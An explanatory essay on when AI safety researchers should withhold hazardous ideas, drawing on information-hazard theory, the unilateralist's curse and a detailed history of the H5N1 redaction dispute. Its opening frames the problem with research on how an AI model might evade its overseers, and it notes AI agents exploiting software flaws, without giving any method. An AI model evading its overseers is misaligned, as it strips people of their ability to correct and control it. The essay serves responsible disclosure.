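# When AI safety researchers should withhold speculative hazardous ideas from publication

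## What makes an idea risky to publish, and how the decision can be framed

Scientists normally publish what they find, which lets others check, correct and build on it. But a small share of results could help someone cause serious harm. Biologists have argued over such results for decades, most publicly over the H5N1 bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012. AI safety researchers now face the same problem. A paper on how an AI model might evade its overseers could help both people who want to fix the weakness and people who want to exploit it.

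The decision is hardest when the hazard is speculative, meaning that someone has argued for the danger but no one has demonstrated it. The researcher may be wrong about the danger or about the idea itself, and if the idea turns out to be useful, withholding it keeps others from using it. Unlike publication, though, the decision to withhold an idea can be reversed later.

### Information hazards

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) introduced most of the subject's vocabulary. An information hazard is a risk from spreading true information, which may cause harm directly or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom classified these hazards partly by what is communicated, and three of the types matter here.

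A school exam provides harmless examples of three kinds of hazard. The answer key to next week's exam is a data hazard, because it is specific information that a pupil can use as it stands. The remark that the teacher reuses old questions is an idea hazard, since it contains no answers but lets a pupil work out the rest. If the old papers have sat in the library for years, almost unread, and the head teacher puts up a notice asking pupils to leave them alone, the notice creates an attention hazard. It adds no new information and only directs pupils to the papers.

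Bostrom's example of an idea hazard was the idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb, which might be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. Drawing attention to an idea can also be risky, because an adversary has countless ways of doing harm and worried discussion narrows the choice. For example, Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, note that American concern about bioterrorism prompted Al-Qaeda to begin its own bioterror programme. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, a commentary on pandemic research, deliberately omits citations to hazards that are already public, on the grounds that each new link makes the details a little easier to find.

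Removing technical details deals with data hazards but does much less about the other two, as a recent case in software security shows. *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Madhavapeddy, 2026) describes repairing a flaw in an open-source web library. Within about ten minutes of the proposed repair becoming public, automated probes for the same flaw were reaching Madhavapeddy's own website, and Madhavapeddy's AI agents could find the flaw from a rough notion of what it concerned. The post also cites an older experiment by Fang and colleagues, in which a GPT-4 agent exploited 87% of 15 known vulnerabilities with their official descriptions and 7% without them. An official description contains much more information than a rumour, so the experiment supports a weaker claim than the post's title. Still, the gap is large, and the agents of 2026 are far more capable than GPT-4.

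### Between full publication and silence

Withholding means not publishing one's own result, whereas suppression means removing or forbidding discussion of something other people have already said. A researcher who withholds usually acts before outsiders know there is anything to look for. Suppression begins once the idea is out, requires power over other people, and signals that someone in authority thinks the idea is important. Bostrom warned that clumsy suppression often backfires, citing the "rather dull" memoir *Spycatcher*, which became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it. Researchers have since tried to measure how common such effects are. Bostrom also observed that restrictions on information have often served special interests, and that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to do nothing.

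Someone who does want to respond has several options short of silence:

- *Delay*: publish later, once a fix exists or the risk has fallen.
- *Redaction*: publish the result without chosen details.
- *Controlled access*: give the details only to people who have passed a check and have a stated need.
- *Private warning*: tell those who can fix the problem before telling anyone else.

These options can be combined. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026), two leading AI developers, reported weaknesses in widely used cryptography to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, reported that they also restricted access to the research. Redaction also comes in degrees. *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (Hagendorff, 2019) ranks what a machine learning researcher can release in eight steps, from the idea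 alone through pseudocode, a detailed paper, training data and trained models to a ready-made product. Each step lowers the skill needed for misuse.

Researchers seem to use the middle options rarely, at least in work on AI agents built for hacking. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) reviewed 54 papers on such agents. Half released their code or prompts, and only eight took a concrete countermeasure, such as disclosing the weaknesses they found, restricting access or giving defenders specific advice.

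Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes to make these choices routine by defining four options: public release, release with redactions, controlled access and delayed release. A committee with at least one independent reviewer would assess in writing who might misuse the material and how, and would set a date or condition for reconsidering the decision. A public log would record that a restriction exists and what kind of material it covers, and anyone could appeal to a new committee. These measures would guard against researchers using "hazard" as an excuse for secrecy. Navaie holds that a log entry can make the decision auditable without defeating the restriction. That seems right for data hazards, but for an idea hazard, naming the kind of material withheld may reveal most of what the restriction was meant to conceal.

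### When several groups hold the same idea

A researcher deciding whether to publish is often one of several people who could. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, worked out what follows. Suppose ten groups have each found the same dangerous result. All ten care only about the common good, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging release to be safe. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 0.60. So the chance that at least one of them releases the result is about 40%. For N groups, each with error probability p, the formula is

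1 − (1 − p)^N

When several groups can each publish the same idea, the one that releases it is the one that most underestimates the danger, so the most optimistic judgement decides for everybody. This problem, called the unilateralist's curse, can arise from ordinary errors of judgement if enough people are deciding, even when they are not reckless, selfish or generally biased towards optimism.

A sufficiently rational agent could correct for the curse without talking to anyone, by asking how good release would be if its own estimate were the most favourable in the group. In the paper's model, where estimates carry a random error with a standard deviation of 1, two agents should each act only when their estimate of the benefit exceeds 0.54, and four agents only when it exceeds 1. Hardly anyone can do this calculation for a real decision, so Bostrom and colleagues suggest rougher rules, such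 as deferring to an existing institution, holding a vote, or imagining how a vote would go. The parties could also discuss the decision, but telling the others about the idea may itself be the disclosure in dispute.

The 40% figure assumes that the groups judge independently. Groups that read the same papers and share the same culture will tend to make the same mistakes, and if their judgements matched perfectly, the chance would fall back to 5%. Real fields lie somewhere in between. Even when a group coordinates well, an outsider can reveal what it is withholding. *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* describes a case in which a developer quietly posted a fix for a serious software flaw, while the people who knew about the flaw agreed to say nothing for a few days. Someone else noticed the change, realised what it meant and announced it, which ended the embargo for everyone.

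The risk of suppressing a useful, harmless paper grows in the same way when every reviewer can block publication. Suppose there are ten reviewers, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging such a paper to be dangerous. The paper then has about a 40% chance of never appearing. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with the Norse myth in which the god Baldr could return from the underworld if everything in the world wept for him, and one giantess refused. Giving every reviewer a veto therefore makes it less likely that a dangerous paper is published, but more likely that a useful one is suppressed. A majority vote guards against both errors, and in Bostrom and colleagues' model it comes close to the best achievable result.

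The forum essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* disputes that the curse is much of a problem. It argues that people already face strong pressure to conform and that lone dissenters have done a great deal of good, citing Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may favour lone dissenters, but they suspect that successes are easier to remember than failures, and they think modern science may restrain individuals less than earlier ages did. The essay makes a good case against deferring to others as a general habit, but it is less persuasive about hazardous publication. Doctors could have stopped washing their hands if it had proved useless, but publishing a hazardous idea cannot be undone.

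### When publication helps defenders more than attackers

Whether publishing an idea does net harm depends on whether it helps attackers or defenders more. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out the factors that affect this balance. For attackers, the factors are whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway, which the paper calls counterfactual possession, and whether they can apply it. Publication makes the most difference to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use the result but not to discover it. The same two factors apply to defenders, along with how many people will start working on a solution, whether a good solution exists, and how easily it can spread.

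Software flaws are good candidates for publication by the criteria on this list. Programmers can often write a repair within weeks, the repair removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates carry it to users. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves, so secrecy offers little protection. A weakness in master-keyed door locks, which a computer security researcher published in 2003, was harder to fix. The main remedy was to replace locks by hand, building by building, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. Knowledge of how to enrich uranium is an even worse candidate, since it helps people build bombs without helping anyone build shelters.

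Shevlane and Dafoe argue that much AI research is more like research on locks than on software, because AI misuse often exploits social habits. When criminals used synthetic speech to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, they exploited people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which nobody can patch. Detectors offer only limited protection, because attackers can train their systems to evade them. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing would, on balance, make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. They considered only security effects, not other benefits of openness such as scientific progress and the public's ability to see what laboratories are doing.

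Their framework distinguishes between kinds of AI research, and the distinctions matter for safety work. A flaw in a model that one company runs on its own servers resembles a flaw in a website. The company can fix it for everyone at once, which favours a private warning followed by publication. A flaw in a model whose weights people have already downloaded is more like a flaw in a lock, because the company can't fix every copy.

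The software side of the comparison has also changed since 2020. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the period between privately reporting a serious flaw and publishing it from 90 days to 30, starting in January 2027. The stated reasons are that AI models now help write fixes and that a bug one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another. Madhavapeddy agrees about rediscovery but is less optimistic about fixes, because volunteer maintainers can't check and release them any faster than before. If that is right, a shorter deadline may expose users before a fix reaches them, though a longer one may only leave them exposed without knowing it.

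### A simple test

One inequality can hold most of these considerations. Withhold if

D > B + A + C

D is the expected harm that withholding prevents, calculated by multiplying the probability of misuse if the idea is published, the size of the harm, and the chance that withholding keeps the idea from people who would misuse it. B is the defensive benefit lost by withholding, A is the harm from the attention that withholding attracts, and C is the harm from lost trust and uncorrected errors.

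If, in invented units, the probability of misuse is 0.01, the harm is 1000 and the chance that withholding works is 0.4, then D is 0.01 × 1000 × 0.4 = 4. If B is 2, A is 1 and C is 0.5, the downsides of withholding total 3.5, so the test narrowly favours withholding. But if other groups are closer to the same result than the researcher thought, and the chance that withholding works is only 0.2, D drops to 2 and the test favours publication, even though the idea is just as dangerous.

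The test also applies to the options between full publication and complete withholding, each of which has its own values. In the last row below, redaction keeps the idea from fewer misusers than complete withholding would, but it has much smaller downsides.

| Choice | Chance it works | D | B + A + C | Net gain over full publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold everything | 0.4 | 4 | 2 + 1 + 0.5 = 3.5 | 0.5 |
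| Withhold everything, rivals close behind | 0.2 | 2 | 2 + 1 + 0.5 = 3.5 | −1.5 |
| Redact | 0.3 | 3 | 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 1.2 | 1.8 |

There is a dispute over whether the chance that another group will publish an idea should count against withholding it. If nine other groups each have a 5% chance of publishing, the chance that none of them does is about 63%. Shevlane and Dafoe would not count the other 37% against withholding, because if every group publishes on the expectation that another will, the prediction makes itself true. They advise researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to adopt. The chance that attackers will discover the idea themselves still counts. Shevlane and Dafoe's rule seems better where a field can coordinate, but a researcher who knows that a rival's paper comes out next week has little to gain from following it.

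With a speculative hazard, every term in the test is a guess. There is no record of past misuse from which to estimate a probability, and the size of the harm depends on events that nobody has observed. The researcher may not know who else is close to the same idea. Nobody can list the defences that a withheld paper would have inspired, or say in advance whether outsiders will notice that something is being withheld. In the first example above, lowering the probability of misuse from 1% to 0.8% reverses the answer, and no one can estimate that probability so precisely.

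Lewis and colleagues argue that uncertainty of this kind should usually make researchers more cautious, because underestimating a hazard does more harm than overestimating it. The arithmetic partly supports them. If the harm is equally likely to be 100 units or 10,000, the average is 5,050, and D rises from 4 to about 20. But the same reasoning would justify withholding almost any idea for which someone can imagine a large enough disaster. The defensive benefit may also be just as uncertain, since an early warning might avert that disaster.

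Better evidence would help more than either argument, and secrecy can make it harder to get. In 2013 researchers reported what seemed to be a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise, and they withheld its genetic sequence until a treatment existed. Lewis and colleagues point out that withholding the sequence also severely limited how many groups could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received samples, their tests contradicted the original findings about the sequence and about whether existing antitoxins worked.

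## The H5N1 bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

In December 2011 the US government asked *Science* and *Nature* to remove the methods from two papers on bird flu before publishing them. Four months later it dropped the request and endorsed full publication. The hazard was speculative, because nobody knew whether the viruses in the papers would spread between people or how many they would kill. The scientists and officials involved did much of their arguing in public, so we can see in some detail why the plan failed.

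### The experiments and the Malta talk

H5N1 is a strain of bird flu that began infecting people in 1997. It rarely passes from one person to another, but it has killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. The Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*, a 2013 report for American legislators, counts 615 confirmed human cases and 364 deaths. Experts disagreed about whether the virus could ever evolve to spread easily between mammals. Some thought that since it hadn't done so in 15 years, it never would.

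In 2006 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) convened a panel that made this question a research priority. NIH then funded several projects, including Ron Fouchier's at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Using different methods, both groups made viruses that passed through the air between ferrets in separate cages. Flu researchers use ferrets as a model for people, though a virus that spreads among ferrets may not spread among humans. The virus Kawaoka's group made, built mostly from a milder strain, did not kill the ferrets.

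The NIH panel paid close attention to laboratory safety, but one member, Robert Webster, recalled that concerns about misuse "didn't really surface", according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*. Fouchier already knew of such concerns, having sat on the advisory board for a Dutch code of conduct on biosecurity in 2007. Koos van der Bruggen, who helped to develop the code, said in an interview for Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) that Fouchier had used it when starting the project and was convinced that the work complied with it. Scientists following the code were supposed to think about misuse, but they could not use it to determine whether a particular experiment was acceptable.

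Fouchier announced the result at a flu conference in Malta in September 2011, before either paper had appeared and before any security review. He told the audience that someone had convinced him to do something "really, really stupid", and called part of the result "very bad news". *Science* already had his manuscript. Reporters seized on another of his phrases, "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", which *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* quotes in its account of the press reaction. The talk had already made the idea hazard public, which was the knowledge that a laboratory could make H5N1 spread through the air between mammals. A reviewer could still hope to contain the data hazard, meaning the methods and the exact mutations.

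### The request to redact

The US government sent both manuscripts to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of scientists, lawyers and security experts that advises on research that could be misused but can't block a paper. The board had never before recommended restricting a paper. In 2005 it had supported full publication of work that recreated the 1918 pandemic virus, a decision that its acting chair, the microbiologist Paul Keim, later partly regretted.

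Eight board members received the H5N1 manuscripts on 12 October 2011, and the rest of the 22 voting members soon joined them. Over five and a half weeks they exchanged hundreds of emails and spent more than 24 hours on conference calls. On 21 November they unanimously recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The authors received the recommendation on 1 December, and NIH made it public on 20 December.

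The members explained their reasoning in a statement reprinted in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). They feared that a person, group or government could use the details to build a virus that might kill more people than the 1918 pandemic. They also thought the world needed to know that H5N1 could adapt to mammals, so that governments could prepare. Redaction seemed to serve both aims, since a health ministry could act on the warning without the details.

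Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist on the board, was at first uneasy about redaction because it looked like a slippery slope, but he changed his mind when he learned how easily others could repeat the work. Michael Osterholm, a public-health researcher and another member, stressed that nobody could take the details back once they were public. The board also worried that publication would lead more laboratories to work with the viruses, making an accidental release more likely.

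Keim did not expect the secret to last. In CIDRAP News' *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* (2011), he pointed out that even the details of nuclear bombs had leaked, and described redaction as a way to gain time for vaccines, drugs and a wider discussion. He admitted that no one knew exactly how dangerous the results were, only that research was moving in a dangerous direction. His claim is more modest than the board's formal statement and easier to defend. By his reasoning, redaction would have been worthwhile if it delayed misuse by a year or two and others used the time well.

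The Department of Health and Human Services, NIH's parent department, accepted the advice and passed it on as a request, but it had no authority over the journals. An earlier attempt to dissuade a journal from publishing a sensitive paper had failed. This time the authors and editors partly cooperated. Fouchier's colleague Albert Osterhaus said that the team had "grudgingly agreed" to revise its paper. The team sent *Science* a new version in mid-December but still disagreed with the recommendation. Bruce Alberts, the editor of *Science*, said that the journal's response would depend heavily on whether the government produced a written, transparent plan for giving the missing details to every responsible scientist who asked for them. *Nature*'s editor, Philip Campbell, also insisted that researchers be able to get the full data.

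Both journals had therefore made redaction conditional on a system of controlled access that nobody had built.

### A pause in research and a meeting in Geneva

On 20 January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in experiments to make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals, and in experiments with the viruses that already spread between ferrets. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) records that they extended the pause and ended it a year after it began. The NSABB knew of other H5N1 studies close to publication, and some members had wanted scientists to stop publicising such results until they agreed on how to handle them. The researchers' pause reduced the risk of a laboratory accident and left time for debate, but it did not restrict what anyone could publish.

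The World Health Organization (WHO) then brought 22 people to Geneva on 16 and 17 February. Most were flu researchers. Fouchier and Kawaoka presented their work, Keim attended, and countries where H5N1 was circulating sent representatives. The participants read the full and redacted versions of both papers under tight security. They concluded that the redaction plan would not work for these papers and that full publication was better for public health. They asked for publication to be delayed while the WHO prepared the public and experts reviewed the safety of work with the viruses.

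They argued against redaction because public-health laboratories could use the missing details to look for the same mutations in wild viruses and perhaps notice a dangerous strain early. The details might also help with vaccines. The Congressional Research Service notes that the changes Fouchier's group identified had each already appeared separately in wild H5N1, so a natural virus might one day combine them. A spokesman for Kawaoka's university similarly said in December that the same experiment was already going on in nature.

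The benefit to surveillance was less certain than this makes it sound. Some experts thought existing surveillance was too weak to make use of a list of mutations, and feared that laboratories looking for those mutations would miss others with the same effect. Kawaoka himself argued that looking for the traits that mutations produce was more important than looking for particular mutations. Both groups' results could inform such a search, but a list of mutations would then be less useful than supporters of full publication suggested.

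Both sides also cited how familiar the techniques were. The NSABB feared that others could easily follow the methods if they were published, whereas the Geneva participants thought redaction pointless because a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing. Both claims can be true, because redaction would matter mainly for people in Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone", who could follow the methods but not devise them. Nobody in the debate estimated how many such people there were, or how many of them wanted to cause a pandemic.

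The Geneva meeting's conclusion is strong evidence of what flu researchers wanted. It is weaker evidence about the overall balance of risk, because the WHO had limited the agenda to practical questions about these two papers and two sets of viruses, and the participants, who had mostly spent their careers on flu, were judging colleagues' work. The international lawyer David Fidler observed in Butler's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* that the meeting had not broken the deadlock, since Keim and the US government representatives still opposed full publication.

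### Why redaction failed

The first obstacle was that no system of controlled access existed to decide who qualified for the details, check applicants, send the material securely and penalise anyone who passed it on. The NSABB had recommended in 2007 that the government develop strategies for communicating sensitive research, including restricted publication, but little had come of it. Also in 2007, John Steinbruner, a security expert at the University of Maryland, had studied a scenario much like the H5N1 case. In Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire*, he said that his group had told the board, to no effect, that such a system would be necessary. Keim replied that working out how to distribute sensitive information was "not our job".

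The government began to explore a system in December, after it had asked for the redactions, and had only weeks to settle questions it had not addressed for years. Ken Berns, another board member, later said in *One Study, Two Paths* that there was no good international way to get the details to those who needed them, and that no agency was willing to do it.

Export-control law complicated the planned redactions. In the United States, research that scientists would ordinarily publish counts as "fundamental research" and needs no export licence. Work can lose that exemption if its funder requires a security review before publication. Sharing the details with a foreign scientist may then count as an export, even inside an American laboratory. If a government restricts a paper to approved scientists, those scientists may therefore need licences too. European Union law also exempts fundamental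 research. According to the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council, David Heymann, who chaired Britain's Health Protection Agency, told a workshop in May 2012 that the Dutch government had required a licence for Fouchier's paper because of the planned redactions.

NIH's director, Francis Collins, told the NSABB in March that export controls and other countries' freedom-of-information laws made it impossible to set up selective release quickly. Freedom-of-information laws let members of the public request documents from public bodies, which presumably include many of the laboratories and ministries that would have needed the details, so details shared with them could have become public. Only Scientific American reports that Collins cited these laws, and it doesn't say which countries he meant.

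The people who had the most use for the details also had reasons to distrust the plan. H5N1 was circulating mainly in poorer countries, which supplied virus samples to the WHO. Some had stopped sharing samples freely after learning that the WHO passed them to vaccine manufacturers and the donors got nothing in return. In 2011, after years of negotiation, the WHO's members had agreed on a framework that tied access to samples to a share in the benefits. To officials in a country such as Indonesia, redaction looked like the United States keeping useful results for itself. If those countries had responded by withholding samples, surveillance would have suffered, perhaps more than the redacted details could have helped it.

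Finally, many people already knew the results. Fouchier had presented them in Malta, and the biodefence expert Richard Ebright told Butler that many flu researchers had already seen the papers. Ebright thought that NIH should never have funded the research. But he told Butler and Ledford, in *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, that "Information that's not born classified can't be reborn as classified," and he expected anything still secret to leak online.

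These obstacles lowered the chance that redaction would work and increased the harm it would do to public health, but they did not make the viruses less dangerous. Sharing the details with all the laboratories that needed them would probably have led to a leak. A shorter list of approved readers would have been safer but would have left some of those laboratories out.

### The votes of March 2012

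On 29 February Anthony Fauci, who headed the NIH institute that had funded the research, announced that the government would ask the NSABB to review the papers again. The board met at NIH on 29 and 30 March, with about 60 officials and other observers. Members spent two hours reading revised manuscripts in silence, then questioned the authors. They also received a classified security briefing and unpublished data on the spread of H5N1 in the wild.

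The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity voted unanimously to recommend full publication of Kawaoka's revised paper. It voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further scientific clarification. The NIH director and the health secretary accepted both recommendations on 20 April 2012. Kawaoka's paper appeared in *Nature* on 2 May and Fouchier's in *Science* on 22 June.

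The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasoning of both camps. The majority thought that the revised papers did not enable misuse in the near term, because the mutations they described did not seem to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. It also gave weight to surveillance and international cooperation. To the minority, the modified viruses in the Fouchier paper seemed as dangerous as the wild strain. It thought that the paper gave immediate help to anyone who wanted to misuse it, and that public health was unlikely to see the full benefits soon.

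The two camps disagreed about lethality even though they had read the same manuscript and questioned the same author. Early press reports had described the viruses as lethal to ferrets. In Geneva the authors explained that the viruses were not necessarily lethal, which had not been clear to everyone before. But the microbiologist David Relman, who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, said he had seen no new data showing that the viruses were less virulent than the wild strain. Keim said even the 12 who voted in favour were uneasy about the uncertainty.

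By the time the board voted, it had heard that redaction was effectively impossible, so it had to choose between publishing each paper in full and not publishing it at all. The votes were therefore not an admission that it had been wrong in November. Keim and several other members still said afterwards that they would have preferred controlled access. In the same document that endorsed publication, the board urged the government to build a system for controlled access quickly, and it warned that more detailed information about making the virus both lethal and airborne should stay out of Fouchier's paper. The board had also considered how withholding would affect pandemic preparedness, flu research and international relations, but the Congressional Research Service notes that it never said how much weight it gave each of these.

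On 12 April, Osterholm sent a letter to the board and to Amy Patterson, who directed its work at NIH. He complained that the presentations were one-sided and designed to favour full publication. He also warned that Fouchier had described further sensitive work at the meeting, which would soon bring the same problem back to the board. Patterson disagreed with the complaints. The letter leaked within days, and a Republican congressman, Jim Sensenbrenner, wrote to NIH and the White House to ask how they had reached their decisions. Richards reports in *Flu Review Criticized* that Osterholm had nevertheless voted in favour of publishing one of the papers.

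Relman similarly said that the process felt unbalanced and left him too little time to assess new data that had not been peer reviewed. There was also a conflict of interest, because NIH had paid for the experiments, ran the board, and funded some board members' research. Michael Imperiale, a virologist who voted to publish both papers, was asked whether members might have feared for their funding. He replied, "I'd be lying if I didn't say that that thought crossed my mind", but said he had followed his conscience. Fauci called the idea of retaliation "preposterous". No one has shown that the conflict changed a vote, but the question would not have arisen if a body with no stake in the research had done the review.

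### The Dutch export licence

American approval was not enough for Fouchier, who worked in the Netherlands. The American debate had surprised the Dutch government. Many officials wanted to stop publication but had no law for doing so, so they turned to export controls, which exist mainly to keep weapons technology from spreading. Fouchier at first planned to publish without a licence, which a ministry spokeswoman said could bring up to six years in prison and a fine of $102,000 (CIDRAP News, *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*). He then applied under protest, and the government granted the licence in late April 2012.

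Erasmus Medical Center went to court anyway, to challenge the principle that scientists need a licence to publish. In September 2013 a court in Haarlem ruled for the government. An appeal court in Amsterdam annulled that ruling in 2015, on 22 June according to UNODA (2021) or 15 July according to Arms Control Law. It did so on procedural grounds, holding that the lower court should never have heard the case because the medical centre had received its licence and so had nothing left to appeal against.

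After almost four years, the Dutch courts had not settled the main question, because the appeal court did not decide whether the work was fundamental research, which would have exempted it, or applied research. Fouchier called it fundamental, but at other times justified it by its use in preventing bird flu and developing vaccines. Van der Bruggen found the two positions hard to reconcile. Many scientists who do risky research face the same difficulty, because claiming more practical benefit for it makes it look less like fundamental research.

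The rule was also hard to apply to anything other than journal articles. Fouchier had presented his first results in Malta without a licence, and no government can license every conference talk and email. Van der Bruggen said most people assumed scientists still needed a licence for similar papers, and that anyone who objected should go to court before applying for one. The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences had proposed a permanent independent commission that scientists could consult during a project. The government declined in October 2014, saying its own export-control and biosecurity offices had enough expertise.

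### How much attention the dispute drew

Withholding can create an attention hazard, and the H5N1 papers look like an obvious example. People who had never read a virology paper learned of two that the US government wanted to censor. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* cites a *New York Times* editorial that warned of "an engineered doomsday". Waters reported in *Bird Flu Research Reconsidered* that by the end of February 2012 Osterholm was calling the papers the "two most famous unpublished manuscripts in modern science history".

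These are impressions, and it is unknown how much of the attention came from the attempt to redact the papers. A fair test would compare the numbers of press articles, citations and downloads for the two papers with those for an undisputed H5N1 paper published in the same months in a journal of similar standing.

Even good citation and download figures would be hard to interpret. Fouchier's talk had made the research notorious before the government asked for any changes, and a first demonstration that H5N1 could spread through the air between mammals would have drawn many readers in any case. Comparing the two disputed papers, both of which the board reviewed, would not isolate the effect of Fouchier's alarming talk, because the papers also differed in journal, publication date and the severity of the virus. Citations mostly measure the interest of other scientists, who were the intended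 readers, and download counts do not show who downloaded a paper or why. Neither figure could therefore establish whether the dispute had helped anyone plan an attack.

### What the review changed

The review left most of the papers' scientific content in place. The revised versions explained the purpose and benefits of the research, described the safety measures, and made clearer how dangerous the viruses were to ferrets. Fouchier's paper went through further clarification before *Science* published it. These changes improved the papers, particularly the clarification about lethality, which had been one of the main sources of alarm. An ordinary peer reviewer might have asked for that clarification too, but it was the security dispute that prompted it.

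The review had a larger effect on timing. Kawaoka's paper came out nearly seven months after the board first received it, and Fouchier's more than eight. The review did not cause all of that delay, since *Nature* had not yet accepted Kawaoka's paper in December and both papers also needed ordinary peer review. Keim had hoped that a delay would give vaccine and drug developers a head start. It did at least allow time for the Geneva meeting, the research pause and a new American policy that required federal funders to screen certain research for potential misuse before it began. The policy was released while the board was meeting in March.

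That policy may have been the most useful outcome. The board had argued since 2007 that someone should identify risky projects early, and the H5N1 case showed why. By October 2011 the experiments were complete, the researchers had strong reasons to publish, and one of them had already described the results at a conference. Every remaining option was worse than it would have been at the funding stage. Early screening has limits, though. NIH and Fouchier both knew in advance that the aim was to make the virus airborne, yet Fouchier's group was still surprised when the experiment succeeded.

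The review seems to have damaged trust on every side, although the evidence is mainly remarks by people close to the dispute. Keim said that the investigators, the scientists who would not have received the data, and the officials who had to make redaction work all hated it. The Dutch licence shocked European life scientists, and the president of the Royal Netherlands Academy reacted so strongly that the academy later regretted the tone. Security-minded members of the NSABB came away suspicious of the meeting that reversed their decision. The virologists were willing to accept some limits. They paused their own research for a year, and the two authors prepared to publish without their methods, provided that other scientists could get the methods.

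The editors of *Science* supported an international system that would give sensitive details to people with a need to know. But the editors of *Nature* announced that in future they would not consider redacting key details from any paper or limiting them to selected readers. They had commissioned their own risk assessment, which favoured full publication.

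## Review of dual-use biology since 2012

The US government has extended or replaced its March 2012 policy on screening risky biology four times. The reviews are fairly easy to describe, but it is much harder to tell whether they have made misuse less likely.

### From the Fink report to the 2024 policy

The reviews go back to a 2004 report by the US National Research Council, usually called the Fink report after its committee's chair, the geneticist Gerald Fink. It identified seven types of "experiments of concern", such as making a vaccine ineffective or helping a pathogen spread, and recommended ways to review them. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) traces the federal rules that followed.

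The 2012 policy covered federally funded research that used one of 15 listed agents and toxins and fell into one of seven categories of experiment. Funding agencies then judged whether each project was dual-use research of concern (DURC), meaning that someone could directly misapply the results to cause serious harm. A second policy, in 2014, assigned the initial review to universities and other research institutions, each of which had to set up a review committee. Neither policy covered unlisted agents or institutions without US government funding. Several experts quoted in the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) thought the lists made the rules both too broad, because much work on the 15 agents was harmless, and too narrow, because some work on other organisms was dangerous.

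In 2017 the government added a framework for enhanced potential pandemic pathogens, which are germs that could spread widely and cause severe disease, and that researchers have made more dangerous. A department-level panel had to review any project involving them before the department funded it. The health department already had a similar procedure for some H5N1 experiments, introduced after the dispute over Fouchier's and Kawaoka's papers.

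The 2024 policy merged the two sets of rules, with DURC as Category 1 and the pandemic pathogens as Category 2. COGR, an association of research universities, said the new policy vastly expanded the agents and experiments needing review. Even so, it was narrower than a 2023 proposal, according to *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (Science, 2024). Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for tighter control of such research, told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that the policy deserved an A minus. He found it clearer than the old guidance but regretted that the public would not get detailed information about risky projects.

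| Year | Research covered | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 15 agents and seven types of experiment | The funding agency |
| 2014 | The same | The institution's committee, then the funding agency |
| 2017 | Work expected to produce enhanced pandemic pathogens | A department-level panel, before funding |
| 2024 | Both kinds, with longer lists | The institution and the agency, plus a department-level panel for Category 2 |
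| 2026 | Any biological agent, with seven outcomes of concern | The institution, then one body for the whole government |

### One project, step by step

Suppose a virologist wants to know whether an animal virus could adapt to infect a new species. Under the 2024 policy, the project would have gone through these steps:

1. The virologist compares the virus and the expected results with the two categories.
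2. If NIH is considering the project for funding, it asks for more material. The university's committee then decides whether the work belongs in Category 1, Category 2 or neither.
3. The university sends NIH the committee's assessment and a plan for reducing the risks.
4. NIH reviews both. For a Category 2 project, a department-level panel also weighs the risks against the benefits.
5. If NIH pays for the work, the plan becomes a condition of the grant, and the committee keeps checking the project against it.

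Step 3 addresses publication before there are any results to publish. Under the earlier DURC policies, the plan could already specify where and when the researchers would communicate their results, what they would include, and possibly who would receive them. The U.S. government's guidance for the 2024 policy also had a section on communicating findings responsibly. For example, the virologist might agree to show NIH a draft before giving any conference talk. Such an agreement would have been useful before Fouchier's talk in Malta. But these promises can bring the research under export controls, which had also been an obstacle to redacting the H5N1 papers.

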